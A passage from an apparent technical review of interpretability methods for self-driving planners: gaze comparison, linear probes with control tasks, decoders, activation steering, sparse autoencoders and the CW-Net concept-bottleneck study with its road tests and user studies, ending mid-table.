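Disagreement with gaze is no more conclusive, partly because gaze maps leave out peripheral vision. Palazzi and colleagues observed that drivers often don't look directly at road signs, oncoming cars or pedestrians on the pavement, which they attribute to drivers' ability to perceive things near the point they are looking at. A network that highlights an oncoming car the driver didn't look at directly would score lower against the gaze map, even if the driver had also taken the car into account.

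People also look at things they don't act on. DR(eye)VE includes stretches where the driver looked at an advertisement, and in similar scenes one AEGIS participant looked mainly at a roadside fence while another watched the car ahead. Averaging across people removes much of this noise, but not the glances most drivers share, such as a check on a pedestrian who turns out to be waiting. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) notes that gaze data records where drivers looked rather than where they should have looked for safety.

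Finally, people have to look at things one after another, whereas a network with several cameras can process every view at once. For each path it is considering, *GGDriver* (2026) examines the parts of its four camera images that lie along that path. *GGDriver* calls this "gaze", though it is unrelated to human eye movements. This method improved the planner's score for staying on drivable road by 6.0 points. No driver could inspect every possible path this way, so a mismatch with human gaze would not be a fault.

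### Using disagreement to choose scenes for testing

Despite these objections, human gaze can be useful even if it isn't a standard of correct driving. Engineers have far more recorded driving than they can examine, and they can find scenes worth testing by looking for gaps between a network's map and human gaze.

The BDD-A study gives some evidence that this could work. Xia and colleagues measured how far each frame's gaze map departed from the average for its clip, and sampled the unusual frames more often when training their gaze predictor. This raised the correlation from 0.41 to 0.44 on the test frames with the most unusual gaze. The gain is small, but it suggests that unusual gaze helps identify moments that ordinary driving data underrepresents.

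In one BDD-A clip, a car has a green light and a pedestrian talking on the phone is about to cross. The viewers looked at the pedestrian. If a driving network's saliency map did not highlight the pedestrian, an engineer could edit the pedestrian out of the scene and run the network again. A large change in the planned speed would mean the network had responded to the pedestrian and the map was wrong. If the speed did not change, the network might not have responded to the pedestrian, or something else might also have made it slow down.

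To test whether gaze data is worth collecting, engineers could run the same edits on randomly chosen scenes and compare how many faults each selection reveals. Even if the gaze-based selection reveals more, engineers can't use gaze to find a hazard that all the viewers missed or a shortcut that the network takes while highlighting the right object.

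## Linear probes and decoders of latent features

To test whether a driving network's latent features encode specific information, such as whether a pedestrian is about to step into the road, researchers freeze the network and train a linear probe, a simple classifier or regressor, on those features. A saliency map that highlights the pedestrian does not show whether the network encodes this information, even if a human driver looked at the same pedestrian.

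### The probe and its controls

Let h be the vector that a driving network computes at some layer for one camera frame, and suppose that someone has labelled every frame with the colour of the traffic light. The probe is

p(y | h) = softmax(Ah + b)

where A has one row of weights per colour and b has one bias per colour. Training adjusts only A and b. For a quantity such as speed, the probe is a linear regression, ŷ = Ah + b. If the probe gets the colour right on new recordings, h contains the colour in a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

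A probe's high score means little without a baseline, such as the score of a probe on the network's raw input. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) grouped a planner's internal features by which ones were active together. The most active group matched the route command (left, right or straight on) in 98.3% of scenes. But this planner receives the route command as an input, so a probe on the raw input would score 100%. The result describes how the planner organises its features, but it is not evidence that the planner worked out the route from the road.

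A probe can also be compared with one fitted to a copy of the network with random weights. Random layers mix their inputs nonlinearly, which can make some facts easier for a linear probe to pick out, so only the improvement over the random copy is due to what the network learned.

The probe may also have learned the task by itself. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed the language model ELMo for both real parts of speech and control labels. The control labels gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared. Grammatical knowledge doesn't help with random labels, so a probe can do well only by memorising each word's label. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the control labels.

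A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, giving a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The larger probe was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real labels, and it could memorise most of the random ones. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units lowered its score on the random labels to 80.6%, while its score on the real labels barely changed, at 97.2%.

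Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer may just make individual words easier to recognise.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that a good score on random labels can come from the features rather than the probe, because features that record which word is present make random labels easier to learn. The paper's own prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on random labels, which made it look like the least selective probe tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. Low selectivity is therefore a reason for doubt, but it doesn't prove that the information is missing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) interprets low selectivity in much the same way.

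The recorded drive is probably the easiest thing to memorise in driving data. Neighbouring frames look alike, so a probe can score well on a test frame by recognising the drive it came from. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) guard against this by testing their probes only on drives the probes were not trained on. They also train another probe to identify the drive and deduct points if it succeeds.

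### Information the planner doesn't use

Even a probe that passes every control shows only that the information is there. Suppose c is 1 if the car ahead has stopped and 0 if the road is clear, and r is 1 if the light is red and 0 if it is green. A small network stores both facts in two neurons, h₁ = c + r and h₂ = c − r. Its planner then brakes at

a = 1.5h₁ + 1.5h₂ = 3c metres per second squared.

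A probe for the light computes ½h₁ − ½h₂, which is exactly r.

| Scene | h₁, h₂ | Probe for red light | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road, green light | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 m/s² |
| Clear road, red light | 1, −1 | 1 | 0 m/s² |
| Stopped car, green light | 1, 1 | 0 | 3 m/s² |
| Stopped car, red light | 2, 0 | 1 | 3 m/s² |

The probe is right in every scene, yet this car drives through a red light whenever the road ahead is clear. The planner uses both neurons, and both carry information about the light, but that information cancels out in the sum. An engineer who saw only the probe's perfect score might conclude that the car responds to red lights. Changing r and rerunning the planner would reveal the fault, because the braking would stay the same.

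### Decoding a map or an image

A decoder D turns latent features h into an image m̂ = D(h), such as a top-down map of the road or a reconstruction of the camera image. The image is much easier to read than a table of probe scores, because an engineer can see, for example, whether a pedestrian in the scene appears on the map.

Researchers can train a decoder afterwards on frozen features, which makes it a large probe, or they can train it together with the planner. Joint training minimises a combined loss,

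L = L_plan + λL_map

where L_plan measures how far the planned path is from the recorded one, L_map measures the errors in the map, and λ sets how much the map counts. L_map pushes the shared layers to put map information into h. But L_plan rewards only a path close to the recording, and neither term rewards the planner for using the map information. If the car's speed is enough to match most recorded paths, as it was on nuScenes, both losses can be low while the planner ignores the map.

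This may be why TransFuser planned a path that cut across its own fairly accurate map. An engineer looking at the map alone would have seen nothing wrong. Gagvani and colleagues similarly think that outputs such as predicted occupancy give clues to how a model understands a scene but little insight into its inner workings. Their own planner learns to produce a depth image during training, solely to make its visual features keep geometric information.

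Large decoders have the same weakness as Hewitt and Liang's larger probe. A decoder that has learned from thousands of maps can draw a kerb where kerbs usually are, even if h contains no information about one. Giving the decoder features from an unrelated frame helps to reveal this, because anything it still draws correctly must come from its training. Information missing from a decoder's output may still be in the features, as with the colour of traffic lights, which UniAD's maps don't show.

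### Predicting where other vehicles will go

Driving researchers have used probes since at least 2021, when Xiao, Codevilla and colleagues published *Action-based Representation Learning for Autonomous Driving*. They froze encoders that had learned from expert actions and trained simple output layers to predict affordances, which are facts about a scene that bear directly on how to drive. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), Jeon, Kim and colleagues probed driving policies for the future positions of other vehicles and then altered those predictions inside the network.

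The researchers studied a transformer trained by behaviour cloning, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and SMART, an existing model that forecasts the paths of many vehicles at once. All three used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which consists of nine-second recordings with ten steps per second. The models receive lists of vehicles and map elements, not camera images, so any failure to predict a vehicle's movement can't result from failing to detect it in an image. Because of limits in the simulator, the researchers left out scenes with traffic lights or overpasses when training the first two policies, which left about 90,000 scenes.

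The probes use an 8 × 8 grid around the policy's own car, with cells 12.5 metres wide. For each nearby vehicle, a probe predicts which cell the vehicle will occupy 1, 2, 3 or 4 seconds later. Jeon and colleagues scored the probes by F1, averaged over the cells so that the busiest ones didn't dominate, and subtracted the score of a probe trained on the raw input. The table shows this gain for two of the policies.

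| Policy | Training scenes | Gain, 1 second ahead | Gain, 4 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 100 | 0.020 | 0.012 |
| Behaviour cloning | 10,000 | 0.070 | 0.019 |
| Behaviour cloning | 80,000 | 0.061 | 0.016 |
| Reinforcement learning | 100 | 0.049 | 0.057 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10,000 | 0.056 | −0.008 |

The gains are small. For behaviour cloning, the total F1 score for other vehicles stayed below 0.10 out of 1, whereas probes for the future position of the policy's own car scored above 0.50. More training data helped only up to a point, and with 10,000 scenes the reinforcement-learning policy's features were no better than the raw input for predicting four seconds ahead. SMART did about as well as the largest behaviour-cloning policy at one second, but its gain held steady at longer horizons, as expected of a forecasting model.

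The raw-input baseline is essential here because the input already contains the vehicles' current states. However, it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from training. A linear probe on the raw input can't multiply speed and direction, and even an untrained network might do some of this. Probing an untrained copy of the network would isolate the effect of training.

Jeon and colleagues also tested whether the features hold more information about the vehicles that matter for driving. With 100 training scenes, the probe's advantage over the raw input depended little on how close a vehicle would soon be. With 10,000 or more, the advantage was larger for vehicles that would be near the car one second later. Among nearby vehicles, however, it was no clearer for those approaching than for those moving away, so the features did not single out the vehicles the car might hit.

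### Crashes and empty roads

To see what happens before a crash, the researchers calculated the relative change in the probability that the probe assigned to each grid cell, (w − ā) / ā, where w is the probability in the run-up to the crash and ā is the cell's average over full drives. If a cell's probability rises from its usual 0.02 to 0.05, the result is 1.5, a 150% increase.

In the behaviour-cloning policy, the signal was weak and spread out at 40, 30 and 20 steps before the collision. The region around the car stood out clearly only in the last 10 steps (one second). The reinforcement-learning policy showed a similar pattern, although it crashed too rarely to fill in much of the grid. One second is too short to stop a car travelling at 50 km/h, which needs about 1.7 seconds even when braking hard at 8 m/s².

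The comparison covers only drives that ended in a crash, so it does not establish that the policies crashed because they predicted the danger too late. It leaves out drives in which a policy predicted a conflict early and braked to avoid a crash, so late predictions would be common in this sample even if they were rare overall. Comparing crashes with near misses that began in the same way would show whether early prediction separates them.

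To test driving directly, Jeon and colleagues randomly removed some or all of the other vehicles from 10,000 unseen scenes and let the policies drive in simulation. When the policy's car was alone, it left the road more often and made worse progress towards its goal, even though it had no other vehicles to avoid. Training on more scenes reduced the problem.

The researchers conclude that the policies partly rely on other vehicles in a spurious way, perhaps as a guide to where the road goes. Alternatively, empty roads may have been unfamiliar because the training data contains few of them. The two explanations are hard to separate, and both are concerning because the map and the goal were still in the input. Probes offer limited help here. In one example, the decoded plan stopped pointing towards the goal when the car drove alone, but only after the car had crashed, so the bad plan may have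 been a consequence of the crash rather than its cause.

### Changing a prediction inside the network

Jeon and colleagues then tested whether the plan depends on what the network predicts about another vehicle. The method reuses the probe's weights. Each grid cell has its own row of weights, and moving a vehicle's features in the direction of that row raises the probe's score for that cell. Let gₒ be the 128 numbers that represent vehicle o at an early layer, and let wₛ be the row for the cell where the researchers want the vehicle to be at future time s. The edited features are

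g′ₒ = gₒ + (α/4) Σₛ wₛ

where the sum runs over the four future times and α sets the strength of the change. The features of every other vehicle stay the same. The rest of the network then runs as usual, and a second probe, at a later layer, decodes where the policy's own car now plans to go.

Suppose the vehicle has two features instead of 128, with values (0.2, 1.0), the four rows average (0.7, 0.3), and α is 2. The edit adds (1.4, 0.6), so the features become (1.6, 1.6). The average score for the chosen cells rises from 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.44 to 0.7 × 1.6 + 0.3 × 1.6 = 1.6, and the first probe's output now indicates that the vehicle is heading for those cells.

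In most cases, the researchers altered another vehicle's predicted path in a way that should change the plan, for example by placing the vehicle on the car's own route. In the rest, they replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one and checked whether the plan improved. They labelled 100 scenes by hand for each model and discarded unsuitable ones, such as very short drives. The table shows the number of cases in which the decoded plan changed as it should.

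| Intervention | Behaviour cloning | Reinforcement learning | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 36 of 59 | 37 of 58 | 40 of 64 |
| Other vehicle's path altered | 28 of 43 | 32 of 53 | 33 of 51 |
| Wrong prediction corrected | 8 of 16 | 5 of 5 | 7 of 13 |
| Plan should change route | 20 of 23 | 12 of 21 | 13 of 23 |
| Plan should speed up | 4 of 15 | 11 of 16 | 13 of 18 |
| Plan should slow down | 4 of 5 | 9 of 16 | 8 of 9 |

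The bottom three rows break down the cases with an altered path, although the paper's figures for SMART add up to 34 of 50 instead of 33 of 51. The behaviour-cloning policy nearly always changed its route to avoid a conflict, but it rarely sped up when the researchers moved the vehicle in front further away. The coarse grid may explain some of these failures, because a car can speed up noticeably and stay in the same 12.5-metre cell.

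This is much stronger evidence than a probe score. In the two-neuron network, moving the features along the probe's direction would leave the braking unchanged, whereas here the decoded plan changed in about six cases out of ten. In a few examples, the researchers also steered the other vehicle towards random cells, which sometimes left the plan unchanged and sometimes made it zigzag. They don't give a success rate for these random edits, so it is unclear how many of the 36, 37 and 40 changes in the table a random edit of the same size would have produced.

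Adding a probe's direction to the features may also change more than the probe's label suggests. Suppose the probe in the two-neuron example had learned only from scenes in which a red light always came with a stopped car. It could then be right every time using ½h₁ alone. Adding that direction would raise the braking by 0.75 m/s², and an engineer would wrongly conclude that the planner responds to red lights. In Jeon and colleagues' experiment, the direction for "vehicle in the cell ahead" could also carry information about speed or lane position.

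The measured effect is also a change in what a second probe decodes from a layer before the output. The car didn't drive the new plan, and the avoided collisions were between decoded positions. Jeon and colleagues had already used the simulator to test vehicle removal, and running the edited policies in it would show whether the changes affect steering and speed. Even then, the result might not extend beyond policies that receive a structured list of vehicles, because a camera-based network may have no separate features for each vehicle that a researcher could edit.

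*Refit the Probe* (2026) gives a related warning about experiments that delete a probe's direction instead of adding it. Its subtitle says that removing a single direction "is not a necessity test". If a network stores the colour of the light in two places, deleting one may change nothing even though the planner uses the colour.

### Control vectors and sparse autoencoders

A control vector is a direction that researchers add to a network's features to change its behaviour, and they can find one without a probe. Taş and Wagner (2024), in *Words in Motion*, did this for three transformers that forecast the movement of road users from their past positions and a map. To get a speed vector, they paired the features of slow and fast road users, subtracted one from the other, and found the main direction of these differences by principal component analysis. They then added the vector v to the features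 h at a chosen strength τ:

h′ = h + τv

The forecast speeds rose and fell almost in proportion to τ. In a model trained on Waymo data, the correlation was 0.988 for changes of up to 50% either way. This test measures the model's output, so it avoids the main weakness of the experiment by Jeon and colleagues. However, the model forecasts where road users will go, and its forecasts are not used to drive a car.

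A control vector is labeled according to the examples used to make it, but it may also have other effects. The angle between the speed vector and the vector that turns a pedestrian into a vehicle was only 10.9 degrees, which Taş and Wagner expected because vehicles usually move faster than pedestrians. An engineer who increases a pedestrian's "speed" in this model may therefore also make the pedestrian more like a vehicle.

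Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to separate such mixtures. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, as both neurons did in the example with the stopped car and the red light. An SAE rewrites the features as a sum of a few learned directions, in two steps:

s = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec s + b_dec

The first step computes a code s, in which ReLU sets negative values to zero. The second step uses s to compute ĥ, a reconstruction of the original features h. Training reduces the difference between h and ĥ and adds a penalty on the size of the values in s, which tends to make most of them zero. Some versions keep only the k largest values.

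For the two-neuron network, an ideal SAE would learn the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). It would compute s₁ = ½(h₁ + h₂) and s₂ = ½(h₁ − h₂), which equal c and r respectively. One entry of the code would represent "stopped car" and the other "red light", without any labelled frames. But training doesn't require the directions to match human concepts, so someone still has to work out what each entry represents, usually by looking at the scenes in which it is most active.

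Taş and Wagner refined their control vectors with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), computing the differences between slow and fast in the SAE's code and decoding the result. This raised the correlation between τ and the change in speed only slightly, from 0.988 to 0.993. It did not help separate speed from type of road user, since the angle between those two vectors shrank to 7.8 degrees.

In their most practical test, the researchers halved the future speeds in a set of Waymo recordings, so that a model trained on normal traffic would forecast too much movement. Adding the refined vector at τ = −50, which slows forecasts by about half, reduced the error of the best forecast (minADE) from 3.27 to 1.17 metres. The researchers could choose a suitable setting because they knew how much they had slowed the traffic, but settings of −30 and −70 also helped.

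### Sparse autoencoders in camera-based planners

In 2026, researchers applied SAEs to camera-based planners. The planner studied by Gagvani and colleagues receives one front-camera image, four seconds of the car's past motion and the route command. The SAE analyses a single vector in which the planner combines information from all three before it proposes and scores 50 paths.

To measure how much the image contributed, the researchers ran 9,000 images with six combinations of command and past motion. The image by itself accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the SAE's code, and its interactions with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. The remaining two-thirds came from the command and past motion alone. The camera clearly matters in this planner, but a researcher who gives an SAE feature a visual name such as "turning at a junction" could easily be describing the route command.

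Gagvani and colleagues also checked whether features that respond to a hazard cause braking. First they edited images to turn a green light red or to add a stop sign or a pedestrian, and recorded which features changed. Then they amplified each of those features and measured the braking in the new plan. The two effects were in the same direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance, and their correlation was only 0.172. A feature's response to a red light is therefore a weak predictor of how strongly the feature affects braking. The researchers acknowledge that some visually responsive features don't have a clear effect on braking. All their tests were open-loop.

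The SAE had a modest practical use. A small add-on network that used the SAE's code to correct the planner's scores lowered the ADE by 3.44%. The same add-on achieved 80% of that gain with the original features, so most of the benefit didn't depend on the SAE.

Motzkus and Bernhard placed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) inside two planners, GTRS and iPad, just before the stage that scores candidate paths. GTRS has a separate output for each aspect of a path, such as avoiding collisions, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights, so they could set one SAE feature at a time to its average value and measure which outputs changed. Features that were active when a car was close ahead affected every output, including the one for traffic lights. This looks like a learned shortcut, because a car stopped ahead often means a red light. A probe for "car ahead" would have missed this fault, since the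 feature is accurate and the problem lies in how the planner uses it.

The most active features in a scene were often not the ones that most influenced the chosen path. In iPad, removing the rear camera's image didn't change the features at all, although the rear view is useful for changing lanes.

The researchers then switched off three features in GTRS that seemed harmful. On the NAVSIM benchmark, the overall score rose from 0.496 to 0.593, and the score for staying on drivable road from 0.746 to 0.875. The progress score fell from 0.638 to 0.538, so the planner had become more cautious. Part of the gain may be luck, because inserting SAEs of the same type but different sizes, with no features switched off, gave overall scores between 0.418 and 0.552. The original planner scored 0.524.

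Those scores also show a limit of SAEs as explanations. The SAE that Motzkus and Bernhard chose reproduced 99.5% of the variance in the planner's features, but inserting it lowered the score from 0.524 to about 0.497, so the missing 0.5% evidently included information that the planner used. An explanation based on the SAE's code therefore describes a slightly different planner from the original.

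Most of the comparable work on vision-language-action models concerns robots, and *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) calls even that field "significantly underexplored". *Progress Probes P²* (2026) uses linear probes to monitor a robot while it works. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) distinguishes between being able to read a property with a linear probe and being able to use it to steer the model, which fits the results from driving planners.

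A driving VLA would need one more control, because it generates a rationale before it plans. Once it has generated "pedestrian ahead", a probe on its later features could detect the pedestrian from those words alone, even if the features no longer encoded the pedestrian from the image. Researchers could avoid this by probing the features before the rationale begins, or by giving the raw-input probe the text as well as the image.

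## Planners whose decisions pass through named concepts

A linear probe can show that a planner's features contain the colour of a traffic light, but the planner may not use that information. A concept bottleneck model, by contrast, scores its input for a list of concepts that people have chosen, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", and then makes its decision from those scores alone.

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes the concept-wrapper network, or CW-Net, a method that adds such a bottleneck to an existing planner. The researchers, from MIT and the self-driving company Motional, tested it in a real car. *Nature* published a later version of the study in September 2026.

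The planner receives a list of detected objects, a map and a route rather than camera images, so it is a learned driving policy but not an end-to-end network. CW-Net therefore can't explain why the separate perception software detected or missed an object.

### How CW-Net ranks trajectories

The original planner works in four steps:

1. A generator proposes k candidate trajectories, τ₁ to τₖ.
2. An encoder turns the scene into a vector h.
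3. A second encoder E combines h with each candidate to give a vector zᵢ = E(h, τᵢ).
4. A reward layer R gives each zᵢ a score for how closely the candidate resembles human driving, and the car follows the candidate with the highest score.

Kenny and colleagues trained this planner on 80 hours of expert driving with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from what an expert does. CW-Net keeps the first three steps and replaces the reward layer with a concept classifier C and a new reward layer R′:

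cᵢ = C(zᵢ) and r′ᵢ = R′(cᵢ)

The car follows the candidate with the highest r′ᵢ. The vector cᵢ contains one number, called a logit, for each concept. A sigmoid or softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. With a sigmoid, a logit of 0 becomes 50% and a logit of 2 becomes 88%. The screen in the car shows the concept probabilities for the chosen trajectory.

Training adjusts only C and R′, and it has two goals. The concept scores should match labels for the type of scenario, and the new reward layer should pick the trajectory that the original planner picked. The second goal uses a cross-entropy loss, which in its usual form is

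L_rank = −ln [exp(r′_b) / Σᵢ exp(r′ᵢ)]

where b is the original planner's choice. The loss is small when that candidate's reward is well above the others.

An engineer can add CW-Net to a planner without retraining the planner from scratch. An earlier design by some of the CW-Net researchers compared each situation with particular training examples, whereas CW-Net uses general types of scenario. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, CW-Net can show that a scene resembles the training scenes labelled "approaching stopped vehicle", but not why it resembles them.

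### Good driving from inaccurate concepts

The researchers first compared the planner with and without CW-Net in closed-loop simulation on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded drives. The original planner was competitive with the best entries in the nuPlan challenge, although it was weaker at starting from a standstill. Adding CW-Net made little difference. Kenny and colleagues report that every driving measure changed by less than 1%, though two of the errors for starting from a standstill actually changed by 1.1% and 1.3%.

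The two planners can have similar averages and still make different choices in some scenes. The concepts belong to the planner with CW-Net, so they explain the original only where the two agree. This limit doesn't matter if the company's cars use CW-Net, but it would matter to an investigator studying a crash that involved the original planner.

The concept scores were much less accurate than the driving. On held-out data, the 2024 preprint gives a mean accuracy of 54%, with 23% precision, 77% recall and an F1 score of 0.31. If 100 out of 1,000 scenes contained a stopped vehicle ahead, a classifier with these averages would find 77 of them but also raise about 258 false alarms, so about three in four of its detections would be wrong.

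These figures may have improved since the preprint. MIT News' article on the *Nature* version, *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, describes a training set of 130 million labelled examples and calls the concept predictions accurate. But The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* notes that the published validation results still contain classification errors.

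In the preprint, the new reward layer receives only concept scores. Although those scores are often wrong, the layer's ranking accuracy was 0.94 to 0.95, and the car drove about as well as before. The most likely explanation is that the scores contain information beyond the concepts they are named after.

### Concept leakage

Concept leakage occurs when a concept score carries information about the input beyond the concept it names. Mahinpei and colleagues described this problem in concept bottleneck models in 2021. Because the score is a continuous number, its exact value can encode the extra information. If that information improves the final decision, training can lead the network to encode it in the score.

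CW-Net's design makes some leakage hard to avoid. Its labels describe types of scenario, so a label such as "approaching stopped vehicle" applies to the whole scene, but the planner has to choose between several trajectories within that scene. If the classifier reported only the correct scenario label, every candidate trajectory would get the same concept scores and the same reward, and the planner would have no basis for choosing. The planner must therefore rely on differences in the scores between candidates.

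Some of these differences may fit the concept's name. A path that passes farther from a cyclist could reasonably get a lower score for "close to cyclist". But the scenario labels don't require this, and the ranking loss rewards any difference that helps reproduce the original planner's choice.

Suppose there is a stopped vehicle ahead of a car and no cyclist, and the planner considers two candidates. The reward is the logit for "approaching stopped vehicle" minus the logit for "close to cyclist".

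| Candidate | Stopped-vehicle logit | Shown as | Cyclist logit | Shown as | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 2.0 | 88% | −6.9 | 0.1% | 8.9 |
| Continue | 2.0 | 88% | −5.5 | 0.4% | 7.5 |

The car brakes, and the screen shows 88% for the stopped vehicle and almost nothing for the cyclist. The stopped-vehicle score was the same for both candidate trajectories, so the cyclist score determined the choice, even though there was no cyclist. That score might have come to reflect how smoothly a trajectory slows down. A driver reading the screen would naturally, but wrongly, conclude that the car braked for the stopped vehicle.

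The percentages also make the difference look smaller than it is. The reward layer in Kenny and colleagues' equations uses the logits, and the gap between logits of −6.9 and −5.5 is as large as the gap between the logits for 40% and 73%. A screen that rounds to whole percentages would show 0% for both candidates.

### Is the explanation causally faithful?

Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful because the final decision is based solely on the concept scores. The design guarantees that only these scores determine the decision, so R′ must give identical rewards to two candidates with identical scores. This is an advantage over a driving VLA's rationale, which the model can bypass by using the image directly.

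However, the thing named on the screen didn't necessarily cause the decision. In the example with two candidates, the ranking depends entirely on the scores, but an explanation that mentions only the stopped vehicle is still wrong. The scores also explain only the choice between candidates, so if the generator never proposes a safe path, they can't show why.

Engineers could test whether a decision to brake depended on the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" by setting its logit to the same value for every candidate and ranking the candidates again. If the car still chose to brake, differences in that score were not needed for the decision. Engineers could then repeat the test with the other concepts, alone and in pairs, since either of two concepts might have been enough on its own to produce the decision.

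The other test would follow the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang designed for probes. Engineers would train a second CW-Net with the scenario labels shuffled, so that "close to cyclist" no longer meant anything. If this version drove just as well, the original's good driving would not be evidence that its planner bases decisions on the named concepts.

Results like these would also be useful to safety assessors. In *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation*, Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues (2024) consider using concept bottleneck models in arguments about classifier safety. Leakage would weaken an argument that relied on the concept names.

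### Parked vehicles, a traffic cone and a cyclist

For the preprint's road tests, Kenny and colleagues put CW-Net in a self-driving car on a closed course or private lot, with an experienced safety driver behind the wheel. Tomov, who works for Motional and co-wrote the study, describes the planner in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026) as an earlier experimental version with notable gaps.

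In one test, the car repeatedly stopped just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the reason, but the screen showed a high score for "close to another vehicle", and there were parked vehicles nearby. The driver manually steered the car further from them and switched self-driving back on. The score fell, and the car set off.

This fits the idea that the parked vehicles had stopped the car, but moving the car also changed its position relative to everything else, including the passenger zone. The preprint also used a different version of CW-Net here, in which the concept classifier ran in parallel with the planner and did not feed into the ranking. The score therefore worked like a probe, and the claim of causal faithfulness doesn't apply. According to The Rundown's account of the *Nature* version, the concept scores feed into the ranking in the "principal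 architecture", so it is unclear whether the parked-vehicle case still relied on the parallel version.

The experiment with the traffic cone was cleaner. The car always stopped beside the cone, and the driver blamed it. But the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, even though no vehicle was ahead. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place.

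They also compared the recordings from before and after removing the cone, stretching them in time so that they lined up. The distance between the two runs was 1.12 for the concept score and 1.6 for the speed, compared with an average of more than 200 for random pairs of events. The car evidently behaved almost the same way without the cone. Removing a real object is a counterfactual intervention, the physical equivalent of editing an object out of a camera image.

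The experiment ruled out the cone, but it didn't confirm the researchers' explanation that the planner had "hallucinated" a stopped vehicle. The screen shows concept scores only for the planner's chosen trajectory. If the planner chose a stopping trajectory for some other reason, the stopped-vehicle score could have risen because that trajectory resembled those in training scenes with stopped vehicles. The researchers could check this by looking at the scores for candidate trajectories that kept going. If those were also high for a stopped vehicle, the planner was probably treating the scene as if one were there.

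The explanation was still useful because it gave the team a reason to doubt the cone, and the test showed that they were right. They would need to find out what in the object list, map or route produced the high score at that spot.

The cyclist case matters most for safety. The score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1% throughout, even though the car stopped for the cyclist every time. A driver watching only the car would have had no reason to worry, but this driver gradually noticed the low score and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds.

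The researchers later found that the perception software had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable input features for cyclists. The planner had chosen trajectories that would have hit the cyclist, and the car's rule-based safety systems had overridden it and stopped the car.

The driver was right to be more careful, but the low score could have been a false alarm, because a planner could respond properly to a cyclist even if the concept classifier failed to recognise one. The preprint suggests at one point that the low score might mean the training data had too few cyclists or the training loss was unsuitable. Finding the missing input features took a separate investigation.

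This case also contradicts Tomov's claim that if the car brakes, "it's because a given concept triggered it". Here a backup system that has no concepts braked the car. A screen that explains only the planner can mislead people about the car's behaviour unless it also shows when another system has taken over.

### What the user studies measured

The road tests captured only the safety driver's reactions, so Kenny and colleagues also ran an online study with 120 people. Participants saw simulations of the key events in the three cases. One group received the CW-Net explanations, and the control group received generic ones, so that both had a similar amount to read. They all then rated how strongly they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief, such as that the cone had made the car stop.

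The average rating was 3.37 (SD = 1.63) in the CW-Net group and 5.46 (SD = 0.89) in the control group, which is a large effect (Cohen's d = 1.58).

However, the study measured only whether people gave up a wrong belief. Participants didn't have to drive or take over from the car. An explanation that cites nearby vehicles as the cause will probably make people less inclined to blame the passenger zone, whether or not it is true. A third group given a convincing but false explanation would have shown how much of the effect depended on the explanation being right. Without that group, the result is better evidence that the explanations are plausible than that they are faithful.

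The studies in the *Nature* version test understanding more directly by asking people to predict what the car will do. The Rundown describes one study of nine Motional experts and 30 other people, and another that analysed data from 99 participants and compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. The researchers report that concept explanations helped people predict the car's behaviour, including during surprising events in the larger study.

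These results are more useful, because finding an explanation convincing isn't enough to predict a car's behaviour well. But concept scores could help people predict the behaviour without causing it. If a high score for "approaching stopped vehicle" usually comes just before the car brakes, people can learn to expect braking, whatever information the score contains.

Tomov also mentions data from public roads around Las Vegas, but according to The Rundown, a person drove the car during the larger study's public-road recordings. No one has yet shown that CW-Net prevents crashes. The Rundown reports that the researchers' project page describes it as a proof of concept for one type of planner and says that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages. A safety driver with only a few seconds to take over may not have that time.

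## Counterfactual changes to the scene

When Kenny and colleagues removed a real traffic cone, their car still stopped in the same place, which ruled out the cone as the cause. Most hazards are harder to remove from a real road, so engineers usually edit a recorded or simulated scene and run the network again. This can show what the output depends on, provided the edit changes only what they intended.

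### Removing an object and measuring the effect

Suppose a planner slows down in a recording that includes a pedestrian. To test whether it slowed for the pedestrian, an engineer would:

1. Make a copy of the scene without the pedestrian and leave everything else alone.
2. Make a control copy with the same editing tool, this time removing something of similar size that shouldn't matter, such as a litter bin on the pavement.
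3. Run the planner on all three versions with the same speed, route and other inputs. If the planner samples its trajectories, it also needs the same random numbers each time.
4. Compare the three plans.

Let D(x, x′) be the ADE between the plans for scenes x and x′. The effect of removing object o is

E(o) = D(x, x₋ₒ) − D(x, x_c)

where x₋ₒ is the scene without the object and x_c is the control. The table gives an example on a straight road, as distances ahead of the car's starting point.

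| Scene | 1 second | 2 seconds | 3 seconds | Distance from original plan |
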